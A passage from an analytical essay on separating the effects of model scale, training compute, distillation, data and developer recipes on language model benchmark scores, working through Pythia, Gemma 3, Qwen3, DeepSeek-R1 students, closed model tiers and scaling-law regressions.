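The checkpoints help with this because they allow comparisons between models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens. Biderman and colleagues tested the models after 93,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 195 billion tokens, and again at the end. The LAMBADA scores were as follows.

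| Parameters | After 195 billion tokens | After 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| 160 million | 36.8% | 32.8% |
| 1 billion | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| 12 billion | 68.4% | 70.5% |

The extra text helped the larger models and hurt the two smallest. Van der Wal's team saw small models get worse late in training across many seeds, and cites earlier work that traces this to internal representations with too few dimensions for predicting the next token. Over the same runs, the largest model's lead over the smallest grew from 47 points to 52. Even in this family, then, the effect of size on LAMBADA depends on the number of training tokens.

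Compute nevertheless predicts the larger models' scores fairly well. After 195 billion tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model had used 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and scored 68.4% on LAMBADA and 68.6% on ARC-Easy. After 300 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and scored 67.3% on both. The comparison slightly disfavours the bigger model, because its checkpoint comes from the middle of a run, before the last stage of training, when the learning rate is lowest and scores often improve.

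Commercial families seldom hold tokens fixed. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1-billion version of its open-weight Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion version on 4 trillion, the 12-billion version on 12 trillion and the 27-billion version on 14 trillion. From the smallest to the largest,

- parameters grow by a factor of 27,
- tokens grow by a factor of 7,
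- compute grows by a factor of 27 × 7 = 189.

At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, 0.79 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a 189-fold increase would add 1.80 logits, while the 27-fold increase from parameters alone would add 1.13. Anyone who plotted Gemma 3's scores against parameters alone would attribute all 1.80 logits to parameters, although more than a third would come from the extra text. Plotting against compute avoids that error, but it shows the effect of compute only as Google divided it between parameters and text. A developer who used all the extra compute for parameters might get a different result.

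### Teachers and later releases

Google also pre-trained Gemma 3 by distillation. At each token, the model learned from a teacher model's scores for 256 possible next tokens, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities, instead of just the token that actually came next. Some of each model's ability therefore comes from the teacher's training, which the formula 6 × N × D does not count. If the small versions gained more from the teacher than the large ones, the family's curve is flatter than it would be without a teacher, and if they gained less, because a small model cannot absorb as much, it is steeper.

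Training differs more plainly between sizes in Qwen3, since Alibaba gave the small models a different kind of post-training from the large ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-phase procedure called strong-to-weak distillation for the dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and for one mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

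1. The small model trains on answers written by a teacher, some with visible reasoning and some without.
2. The small model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

The teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, so comparing Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B means comparing a student with one of its two possible teachers. The difference in their scores reflects both size and training recipe, and distillation probably makes it smaller than it would be if only size differed.

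The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba also used strong-to-weak distillation for the lightweight Qwen3-VL models. Laskar's team found that accuracy rose with size in that series. Because of the distillation, this result is weaker evidence about scale than it would be in a family like Pythia.

The same report includes an example of post-training mattering more than size. On the 2025 AIME problems, the original Qwen3 models scored 65.6% at 4 billion parameters and 67.3% at 8 billion. A later release of the 4-billion model, which Alibaba labelled 2507 for July 2025, scored 81.3%. The new release gained almost sixteen points with no change in size, whereas doubling the parameters had added less than two. On GPQA, with extended reasoning off, the original 8-billion model scored 39.3%, slightly below the original 4-billion model's 41.7%, while the later 4-billion release scored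 62.0%.

All three models are named Qwen3. If an evaluator plotted the new 4-billion-parameter model and the old 8-billion-parameter model on one curve, increasing size would appear to lower the AIME score by 14 points. The evaluator therefore has to match models by release as well as by name.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, DeepSeek made each one by further training an existing open-weight model on the same 800,000 examples, for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. This shared training data makes the six models look like a clean experiment. On the 2024 AIME problems, the four based on Qwen scored 72.6%, 69.7%, 55.5% and 28.9%, from the largest (32 billion parameters) to the smallest (1.5 billion).

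The students did not all start from the same kind of model, however.

| Parameters | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
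| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |

The two largest Qwen students started from general models, and the two smallest from models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Going from 14 billion parameters to 7 billion therefore changes the earlier training data as well as halving the size. The mathematical starting point presumably helped the 7-billion student on AIME, in which case the 14-point fall understates the effect of size. It may have hurt the same student on a programming test such as LiveCodeBench.

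The 8-billion Llama student gives a rough check because it is about as large as the 7-billion Qwen student but began as a general model. The Qwen student was 5 points ahead on AIME, level on GPQA Diamond and 2 points behind on LiveCodeBench. We would expect this if the mathematical training helped mainly with mathematics, though Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways.

Two of the steps keep the type of starting model fixed. From 32 billion parameters to 14 billion, AIME accuracy fell by 0.14 logits, or about 0.12 for each halving of size. From 7 billion to 1.5 billion, it fell by 1.12 logits, or about 0.50 for each halving. Epoch AI concludes from the series that distillation works less well as the student gets smaller, and these two steps are consistent with that, at least on AIME. A single slope for the whole series would be too steep at the top and would treat the change of starting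 model as an effect of size.

The 2.9-point difference between the 32-billion and 14-billion students also calls for caution because it is smaller than the 3.3 points that each of AIME's 30 problems is worth. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. DeepSeek reduced this source of error by averaging 64 attempts at each problem. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of problems, and a different set of 30 might have favoured a different model.

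The Llama students are a worse pair for measuring the effect of size, because the 8-billion-parameter student started from a base model and the 70-billion-parameter student from an Instruct model, which Meta had already post-trained. The 70-billion-parameter student also scored lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, although DeepSeek trained both on the same 800,000 examples.

R1 itself, which scored 79.8%, also does not belong at the top of the Qwen series. It comes from a different base model, and it learned through reinforcement learning instead of from another model's answers. Although it uses 37 billion parameters per token, slightly more than the largest Qwen student, it has 671 billion in total.

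DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B base, which was the starting point for its largest Qwen student. After more than 10,000 training steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled student scored 72.6%. Size and starting model were the same, so the 25.6-point gap comes from the post-training method and its data. The gap between the distilled students with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters was about as large.

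The effect of size also depended on the training method. In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter dense model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, because their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Distillation brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 55.5%, so an estimate of the effect of size under one method would be wrong for the other. Reinforcement learning did not fail on every model with 7 billion parameters, however. It later brought a mathematics-trained Qwen2 model of that size to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

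### Closed families

Closed models also come in tiers, and models whose names mark them as a higher tier usually score higher. The table gives the central estimates for two generations of OpenAI models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Generation | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 145.6 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.1 | 148.7 | 146.2 |

Estimating the effect of size from these differences requires the models' parameter counts, which OpenAI has not published. Epoch AI judges from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. The 4.4-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is compatible with a large or a fairly small effect of size, depending on how much smaller the mini model is. If it is a third of GPT-5's size, the difference implies a gain of 9.2 points for each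 tenfold increase in parameters. If it is a tenth of the size, the implied gain is 4.4 points, and if it is a thirtieth, 3.0 points.

Publishing the parameter counts would not be enough. Epoch AI assumes the mini models were distilled from the larger ones, so they probably break the condition in the same way as the small Qwen3 models. Nobody outside the company knows whether the tiers were trained on the same number of tokens.

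The size of the difference also depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, and mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. In the French tests by Beauchemin's team, GPT-5 mini outperformed GPT-5, so a slope from one benchmark might even have the wrong sign for another.

Comparisons across generations are even more confusing, because a newer, smaller model can outscore an older, larger one. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model of its generation, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini, which is a tier above it but seven months older. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.7, although Epoch AI describes Sonnet as a mid-size model and Opus as Anthropic's largest flagship model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 eight weeks after Opus 4.1. Someone who compared the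 two only by size would conclude that larger models are worse.

Within a single generation, the larger models again score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2 and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, scored 143.1. Generation therefore confounds comparisons of size, because a newer generation comes with better data and methods as well as any change in the number of parameters. The uncertainty intervals for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 overlap a good deal, so Sonnet 4.5, the smaller model, may not actually be better. But if size were all that mattered, Opus 4.1 should have been clearly ahead.

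### Open and closed models from one developer

Some companies release open-weight models alongside their closed ones, and comparing the two removes the differences between companies. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5 nano and 9 points below GPT-5.

Both models come from OpenAI and date from the same time, so its researchers could in principle have used the same methods and text for both. Richer investors, better-paid staff or several more months of published research therefore cannot explain GPT-5's lead. But OpenAI could have used different data and a different recipe for the model it gave away, and outsiders cannot tell how much the two training runs had in common without a public account of both.

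GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b very likely differ in scale. Epoch AI puts the training compute of gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate it labels "confident", and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 13.5 times as large. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 500, so even the 9-point gap between models from the same company could reflect a large advantage in compute or none at all.

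The developer's choice of what to release also affects the pair. A developer that sells its best model has a commercial reason not to give away one that is nearly as good. It could create a gap by holding back data, training a smaller model or stopping training early, and the scores might look the same whichever it did.

Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 144.9, while the July 2025 version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 145.8. Epoch AI estimates that the closed model used about three times as much compute, but the scores don't isolate the effect of that compute because the models' post-training also differed. The version of Qwen3-Max in the index is an Instruct model, while the open-weight model is a Thinking version, which Alibaba post-trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-Max's score is also very uncertain, with an interval from 140 to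 159.

Reports occasionally name something that a developer's open and closed models share. Google states that Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as the closed Gemini 2.0, so token counts for the two models are in the same units. But a shared tokenizer doesn't imply shared training text, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives no reason to think that the rest of the recipe was the same.

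### From one family to another

A family's curve can also serve as a ruler for models outside the family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out how to do this with 77 open models from 21 families. They first combined eight benchmarks into a measure of general capability, a weighted average that accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between the models. Within each family, they then fitted a straight line,

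capability = w × log₁₀(C / 10²¹) + b,

where C is training compute in FLOP, w is the family's slope and b its starting level. For Llama 2 they found w = 0.52 and b = −0.92, and for Pythia w = 0.17 and b = −0.42.

The lines fit well, with compute accounting for more than 90% of the variation within each family, but a line can fit this well without isolating the effect of compute. If a developer trains larger models on more tokens, or gives smaller ones more help from a teacher model, those differences also change steadily with size, so the slope includes their effects and the line still fits. The Llama 2 line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only three models.

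Turning the equation round gives the compute that a family would need to reach a given level of capability:

C = 10²¹ × 10^((capability − b) / w).

Ruan and colleagues call this kind of figure the model's equivalent FLOP in the chosen family. They can calculate it for GPT-4 or any other closed model, because it requires only benchmark scores. Suppose a closed model has a capability of 0.80 on their measure. Four of their fitted lines give these equivalent FLOP values.

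| Reference family | Slope, w | Level, b | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | −0.92 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama (first version) | 0.38 | −0.64 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Pythia | 0.17 | −0.42 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

The first three answers differ by a factor of five and the Pythia answer is thousands of times larger, although they all concern the same closed model with the same scores. Each answer describes what the reference family would need, not what the closed developer used.

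The Pythia figure is not a credible forecast even for Pythia, because it extends the line to about 700,000 times the compute of the largest model in the family. Pythia's slope may also be low because its models were too small to do more than guess on some of the benchmarks. Madaan's team trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on the usual form of MMLU stayed near chance until about 800 billion tokens and then rose suddenly. The longest Pythia run stopped at 300 billion tokens. Some of the difference between the families' slopes may come from practice on the test tasks, since giving models equal practice nearly removed it in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo's team.

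Pooling many families in one regression avoids having to choose a single reference family, but estimating a closed model's efficiency from the pooled curve still requires knowing its actual training compute. Suppose the closed developer disclosed that it had used 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 would need 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match that model, so the closed developer's data and training recipe would together provide a compute multiplier of about 4 relative to Meta's. The Llama 2 curve does not show how much of that multiplier comes from the data and how much from the recipe.

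## Statistical estimates and the case for scale

Comparisons within one model family hold data and recipe roughly fixed, but each covers only one developer. A regression can use hundreds of models from many developers to estimate how much scores rise with compute on average, and how far each developer's models score above or below the level expected from their compute. Mertens and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

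### The regression

Their equation for a model's score is

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε.

- Y is the logit of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- C is training compute, and β is the number of logits gained for each tenfold increase in it.
- δ is the effect of the release period, which stands for progress shared by the whole field. The team used three periods and measured the later two against the earliest, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023.
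- ν is the developer fixed effect, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The team estimated one for each of ten major developers, measured against a group of small developers.
- ε is whatever remains, and the team treats it as specific to the individual model.

The slope, β, was 0.789, so the expected score of a model at 50% rises to 69% with ten times the compute. A term of t logits is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(t / β), the same conversion as in the example of the 15-point gap.

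The effect of the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.692 logits, so a developer in the earliest period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692 / 0.789)) to get the same score. The effect of the middle period was almost identical, at 0.702 logits. In this regression, all the shared progress came between the earliest period and the middle one.

Using Shapley averaging, the team found that compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer effects and shared progress together accounted for about 21%, mostly from developer effects, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

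Most of the data came from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open-weight models, where many entries were fine-tuned from the same base models. The 770 leaderboard entries came from only 211 base models. When the team had no separate token count for a fine-tuned model, it used the base model's. The sample therefore contains far fewer than 809 independent training runs, and two fine-tuned versions of one base model can have different scores but the same recorded compute. This helps explain why so much of the variation is specific to individual models.

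### The 80–90% figure

The paper's best-known result is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the highest-scoring models. This is a different kind of number from the 32%. The team took the best models of the earliest and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, added up the terms of the equation for each, and calculated the share that came from compute. That share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

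A share like this depends on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if one starts from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly an 800,000th of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81% instead, with the same data and slope.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a public summary from the researchers' institute, describes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance as "explained by scale alone". That figure comes from comparing each leading model with a hypothetical tiny one, so it does not show how much of OpenAI's lead over an open-weight rival is due to compute.

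The difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 is more informative, because the starting point cancels out. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 logits. Mertens and colleagues divide this difference as follows.

| Component | Where it comes from | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.789 × 3.7 tenfold increases in compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | effect of the last period | +0.7 |
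| Developer | OpenAI's effect minus Meta's | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | change in the logit of the score | +2.5 |

(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Scale alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. The model-specific term then subtracts 1.3 logits, equivalent to dividing compute by about 45. The team interprets this to mean that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. But overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same numbers, because the scale term would be too large and the model-specific term would have to be negative to compensate.

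### The compute behind GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's parameter or token count. For 16 models, including most of the large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the *Models Table* of the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but preferred using them to leaving out the leading closed models. This gave GPT-4.5 an estimated training compute of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6).

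Hardware estimates suggest a much lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. The high ends give 7.1 × 10²⁶ at 50%, still less than a fifth of the regression's figure. Epoch AI has also listed 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, but it groups the model with others whose compute it inferred from benchmark scores, so using that number here would be circular.

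If we keep the published coefficients and change only GPT-4.5's compute, the scale term falls from 2.9 logits to between 1.6 and 2.3. The model-specific term shrinks from −1.3 to between −0.7 and zero. Scale would still be the largest component, but it would account for roughly 65% to 90% of the improvement instead of more than all of it. (Refitting the regression would also change the coefficients a little, especially OpenAI's.)

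The team anticipated the objection and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which left 793 models, and still concluded that scale was the main source of progress at the frontier. In this smaller set, the best model in the last period was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%. The team divided its lead over Llama 2 70B into +1.5 for scale, +0.7 for shared progress, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for the model.

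This table contains an error. It gives a total of +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the components of that total add up to +1.2, and the two scores differ by 1.8 logits.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks wrong. The paper uses 10^25.8 FLOP, or 6.3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much. The paper's calculation probably counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Counting them all would make the figure 18 times too high.

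The rerun was meant to show that the result did not depend on doubtful estimates for closed models. But if we correct one open model's compute to Epoch AI's figure and keep the same slope, scale would contribute about 0.6 logits of the 1.8-logit improvement between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, instead of 1.5. Most of the improvement would then come from something other than scale.

### How steep is the slope?

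The size of the scale term also depends on the slope β, which varies considerably between samples. The last column shows what each slope would imply for the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, based on the paper's compute figures.

| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | Scale term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 2.9 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 3.3 |
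| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 4.1 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 1.7 |

Models near the frontier are in the larger half, where the slope is lowest. The other coefficients of that regression give +0.8 for shared progress and +0.7 for OpenAI's advantage over Meta, which leaves −0.7 for the model. Scale is still the largest part, at about two-thirds of the improvement, but the developer's part has more than doubled.

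One possible explanation is that extra compute helps large models less. Another is that the compute figures are worse for large models, because errors in compute flatten a slope even if they are completely random. Suppose several models had the same true compute but an analyst recorded too much for some and too little for others. Their scores would be similar while their recorded compute differed widely, so compute would appear to matter less than it does. If the errors are unrelated to anything else in the regression, the expected result is

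estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true log compute and E is the variance of the errors.

Errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope most when the models are close together in compute. Suppose the true slope is 0.79 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, so that nine in ten estimates are within a factor of 4.5 of the truth. In the full sample, the standard deviation of log compute is about 0.95 orders of magnitude, judging by the 1,321-fold range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the estimated slope would be 0.67. In a narrower sample with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 0.48, close to the team's estimate for the larger half.

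Random errors could therefore explain the flat slope, in which case 0.467 understates the effect of compute. If the estimates exaggerate how far apart large models are in compute, that also makes the fitted slope too flat. Combining the lower slope with a lower compute figure for GPT-4.5 would then count the same error twice, so it would not show that scale contributed less than one logit.

Confounding may have the opposite effect and make the slope too steep. Developers usually train their larger models later, with better data and methods. The period terms remove only the progress that all developers share, and the developer terms remove only advantages that stay constant. If Meta improved its data each time it scaled up, part of the benefit would appear as an effect of compute.

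Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, faced the same problem when they tried to measure progress in algorithms. They note that compute and algorithmic innovations rise together so closely that it is hard to attribute gains to either. Their solution was to estimate the slope only within model families, where they took the data and recipe to be constant, and then apply it to everyone. Their equation is

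capability = k × ln(C) + b,

where k is the slope and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all from Meta. The slope was 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the corresponding estimates of yearly progress were 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates ranged from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. With the same benchmark scores, changing the slope from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate of yearly progress in methods from 4-fold to 20-fold.

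Both equations also assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt this. It estimates that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older architecture, to Transformers, and a better balance between parameters and tokens. Both save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Since the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, much of the apparent progress from new methods may come from using a few old ones at larger scales. The exact size of these savings rests on extrapolation, but an equation with separate terms for scale and method cannot represent savings that grow with scale.

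Mertens and colleagues tested for a related change by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope was 0.64 in the earliest period, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.80 in the last. The increases were not statistically significant, so the team kept a single slope. However, each increase was smaller than its standard error, so the test could easily have missed a change of this size.

### Developer advantages

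The regression's developer effects are the most relevant estimates for judging whether closed developers have better data or methods. OpenAI's effect relative to small developers was 0.81 logits, with a standard error of 0.69 and a 95% interval from about −0.55 to 2.16. As a compute multiplier, that interval runs from 0.2, a disadvantage, to about 550. Anthropic's effect (0.74, standard error 0.66) and xAI's (0.89, standard error 0.75) are about as uncertain, and none of the three is statistically distinguishable from zero.

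The main reason is that these companies' models are so large. OpenAI's effect is what remains of its high scores after the regression subtracts the part due to compute. If its models used 3,000 times as much compute as the small developers' models, lowering the slope by one standard error, or 0.19, would increase OpenAI's effect by 0.67 logits, which is nearly as large as the effect's published standard error. The same high scores are therefore compatible with either a steep slope and no advantage for OpenAI or a shallower slope and a large advantage.

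The estimates also do not separate closed developers from makers of open-weight models. The effects for Alibaba's Qwen (0.67) and Meta (0.54) are both close to OpenAI's (0.81), given the uncertainty in OpenAI's estimate. DeepSeek's is lower, at 0.28.

Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest advantages, with multipliers of about 60. In a separate analysis, Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models did unusually well for their training compute. They thought the likely reason was that their figures left out the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training data. If so, part of Microsoft's advantage may come from the scale of the models that generated that data.

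Even with a precise estimate of the developer effect, we could not tell whether the advantage came from data or recipe, because Mertens and colleagues include high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models and engineering skill in the same term. The term would also include familiarity with the test format. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo's team, giving models equal practice removed most of the differences between families.

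A developer's average may also be a poor guide to any one of its models. After adjusting for compute, developer and period, the team found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Explaining one model's score by its developer's reputation would ignore most of this variation.

Developers' methods seem to matter more for small models. Between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the compute needed to score about 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. The team estimates that the smaller scale lowered performance by 1.4 logits, while developer advantages raised it by 0.8 and shared progress by 0.7. A student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher, so here again some of the apparent efficiency may come from the teacher's scale.

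### Other specifications and reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues also varied the form of the regression by trying two asymmetric versions of the logit, replacing the three periods with quarters, and then using a smooth trend over months. None of these changes affected the variance shares or the developer effects much. They repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with 785 models. Scale's share at the frontier was 75% for the earliest leading model and 73% for the latest, and the spread in efficiency between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

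These checks are good evidence that the results do not depend on the shape of the curve or the choice of dates. But they all calculate compute the same way, so they cannot reveal an error in the compute figures for GPT-4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.

The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because the team had no data on the compute they use while answering. When the team added the ten it had excluded, including OpenAI's o1, the variance shares stayed the same. Progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

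Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows what this exclusion can hide. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods for reasoning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. By a rough estimate, the new methods let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

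A tenfold multiplier corresponds to 0.79 logits at the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, slightly more than all the shared progress in their regression. Anyone who extended their results to GPT-5 would expect it to perform worse than GPT-4.5 unless another term made up the difference. The leading closed models now reason before they answer, so a finding about models that did not is weak evidence about why the current ones lead.

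Compute may still have been important to GPT-5 outside the final training run, which is all that Epoch AI counts. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, because of the experiments. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Observational scaling laws

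The family lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted are part of a larger method, which they call observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law comes from training models of several sizes with one recipe, while an observational one uses models that already exist. It assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks:

logit of score = a + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃,

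where S₁ to S₃ are capability measures calculated from standard benchmarks. The measures correspond roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming, and together they capture about 97% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

The method predicted well how models outside the fitted set would perform. Ruan's team fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how well 30 larger models would unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. For arithmetic, the team fitted it only to models trained with at most a quarter of that compute. The capability measures gave much better predictions than training compute did. The team also published predictions for future models in May 2024, and these were still accurate four months later for new releases, including Llama 3.1 405B. It also used the results of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would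 perform as agents.

These successes do not depend on knowing why a model is capable. The team did not need to know GPT-4's training compute, because it predicted some of the model's scores from others. Compute equivalents, which express a model's scores as the FLOP a reference family would need to reach them, do not explain the scores either. Ruan and colleagues also note that their method does not account for contamination or for differences in efficiency within a family.

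The results from Ruan's team cast doubt on the assumption in Mertens's regression that the slope is the same for every developer. On the measure of general ability, the slopes of the model families they studied range from 0.13 for Meta's OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama, a Llama family trained further on code. If slopes differ, a developer's advantage changes with the level of capability. By the fitted lines, Llama 2 needs 3.5 times as much compute as the first Qwen family to reach a capability of 0.40, but only twice as much to reach 0.60. A single estimate of each developer's effect would average over such differences and could be wrong for the large models at the frontier.

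### Adding data and architecture

When models are fully documented, an analyst can include some of the data and recipe directly. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded architectural details for 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, along with the proportions of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in their training data. Many developers had not published these proportions, so the team also had the models generate thousands of texts without a prompt and classified the results. Where the training proportions were known, the share of web-like text that a model generated correlated closely with the share in its training data.

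The team then trained a program to predict each model's benchmark scores, starting with only parameter and token counts and adding other features if they improved the predictions. It tested the program on models held out of training. The table shows the average error in percentage points for three benchmarks. The first column of errors comes from guessing the median score every time, and the second from using only parameter and token counts.

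| Test | Median score | Parameters and tokens | With design features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| MMLU (5 examples in the prompt) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by between 3% (on MathQA, a mathematics test) and 28% (on LAMBADA). These results refute the idea that only parameters and tokens matter. On MMLU, however, parameters and tokens alone removed 8.3 points of error, and the design features removed only another 0.4. Adding parameters and tokens first favours scale, because if developers of larger models also tend to choose better data, some of the benefit of that data will be credited to parameters and tokens.

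The proportion of code in the training data was one of the design features most clearly related to scores. Models with more code did better at programming, but above about 20–25% they did worse on several language tests. The team suggested 15–25% as a reasonable compromise. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

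Liu and colleagues called this last result the "negative impact" of web data on truthfulness in the second version of their paper, and a "negative association" in the third. The later wording is better because developers who used less web text may also have filtered it more carefully, or trained their models later, and the records of 92 finished models cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues write that causal claims would need experiments, and they ran some small ones, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text. The results agreed with the analysis for code and, on accuracy, for web data. On another measure, though, a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%.

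None of this can be applied directly to a closed model. The analysis requires parameter and token counts, and the team warns that its method is unsuitable for models outside the range it studied, which included few models with more than 50 billion parameters.

### Can an open developer make up for less compute?

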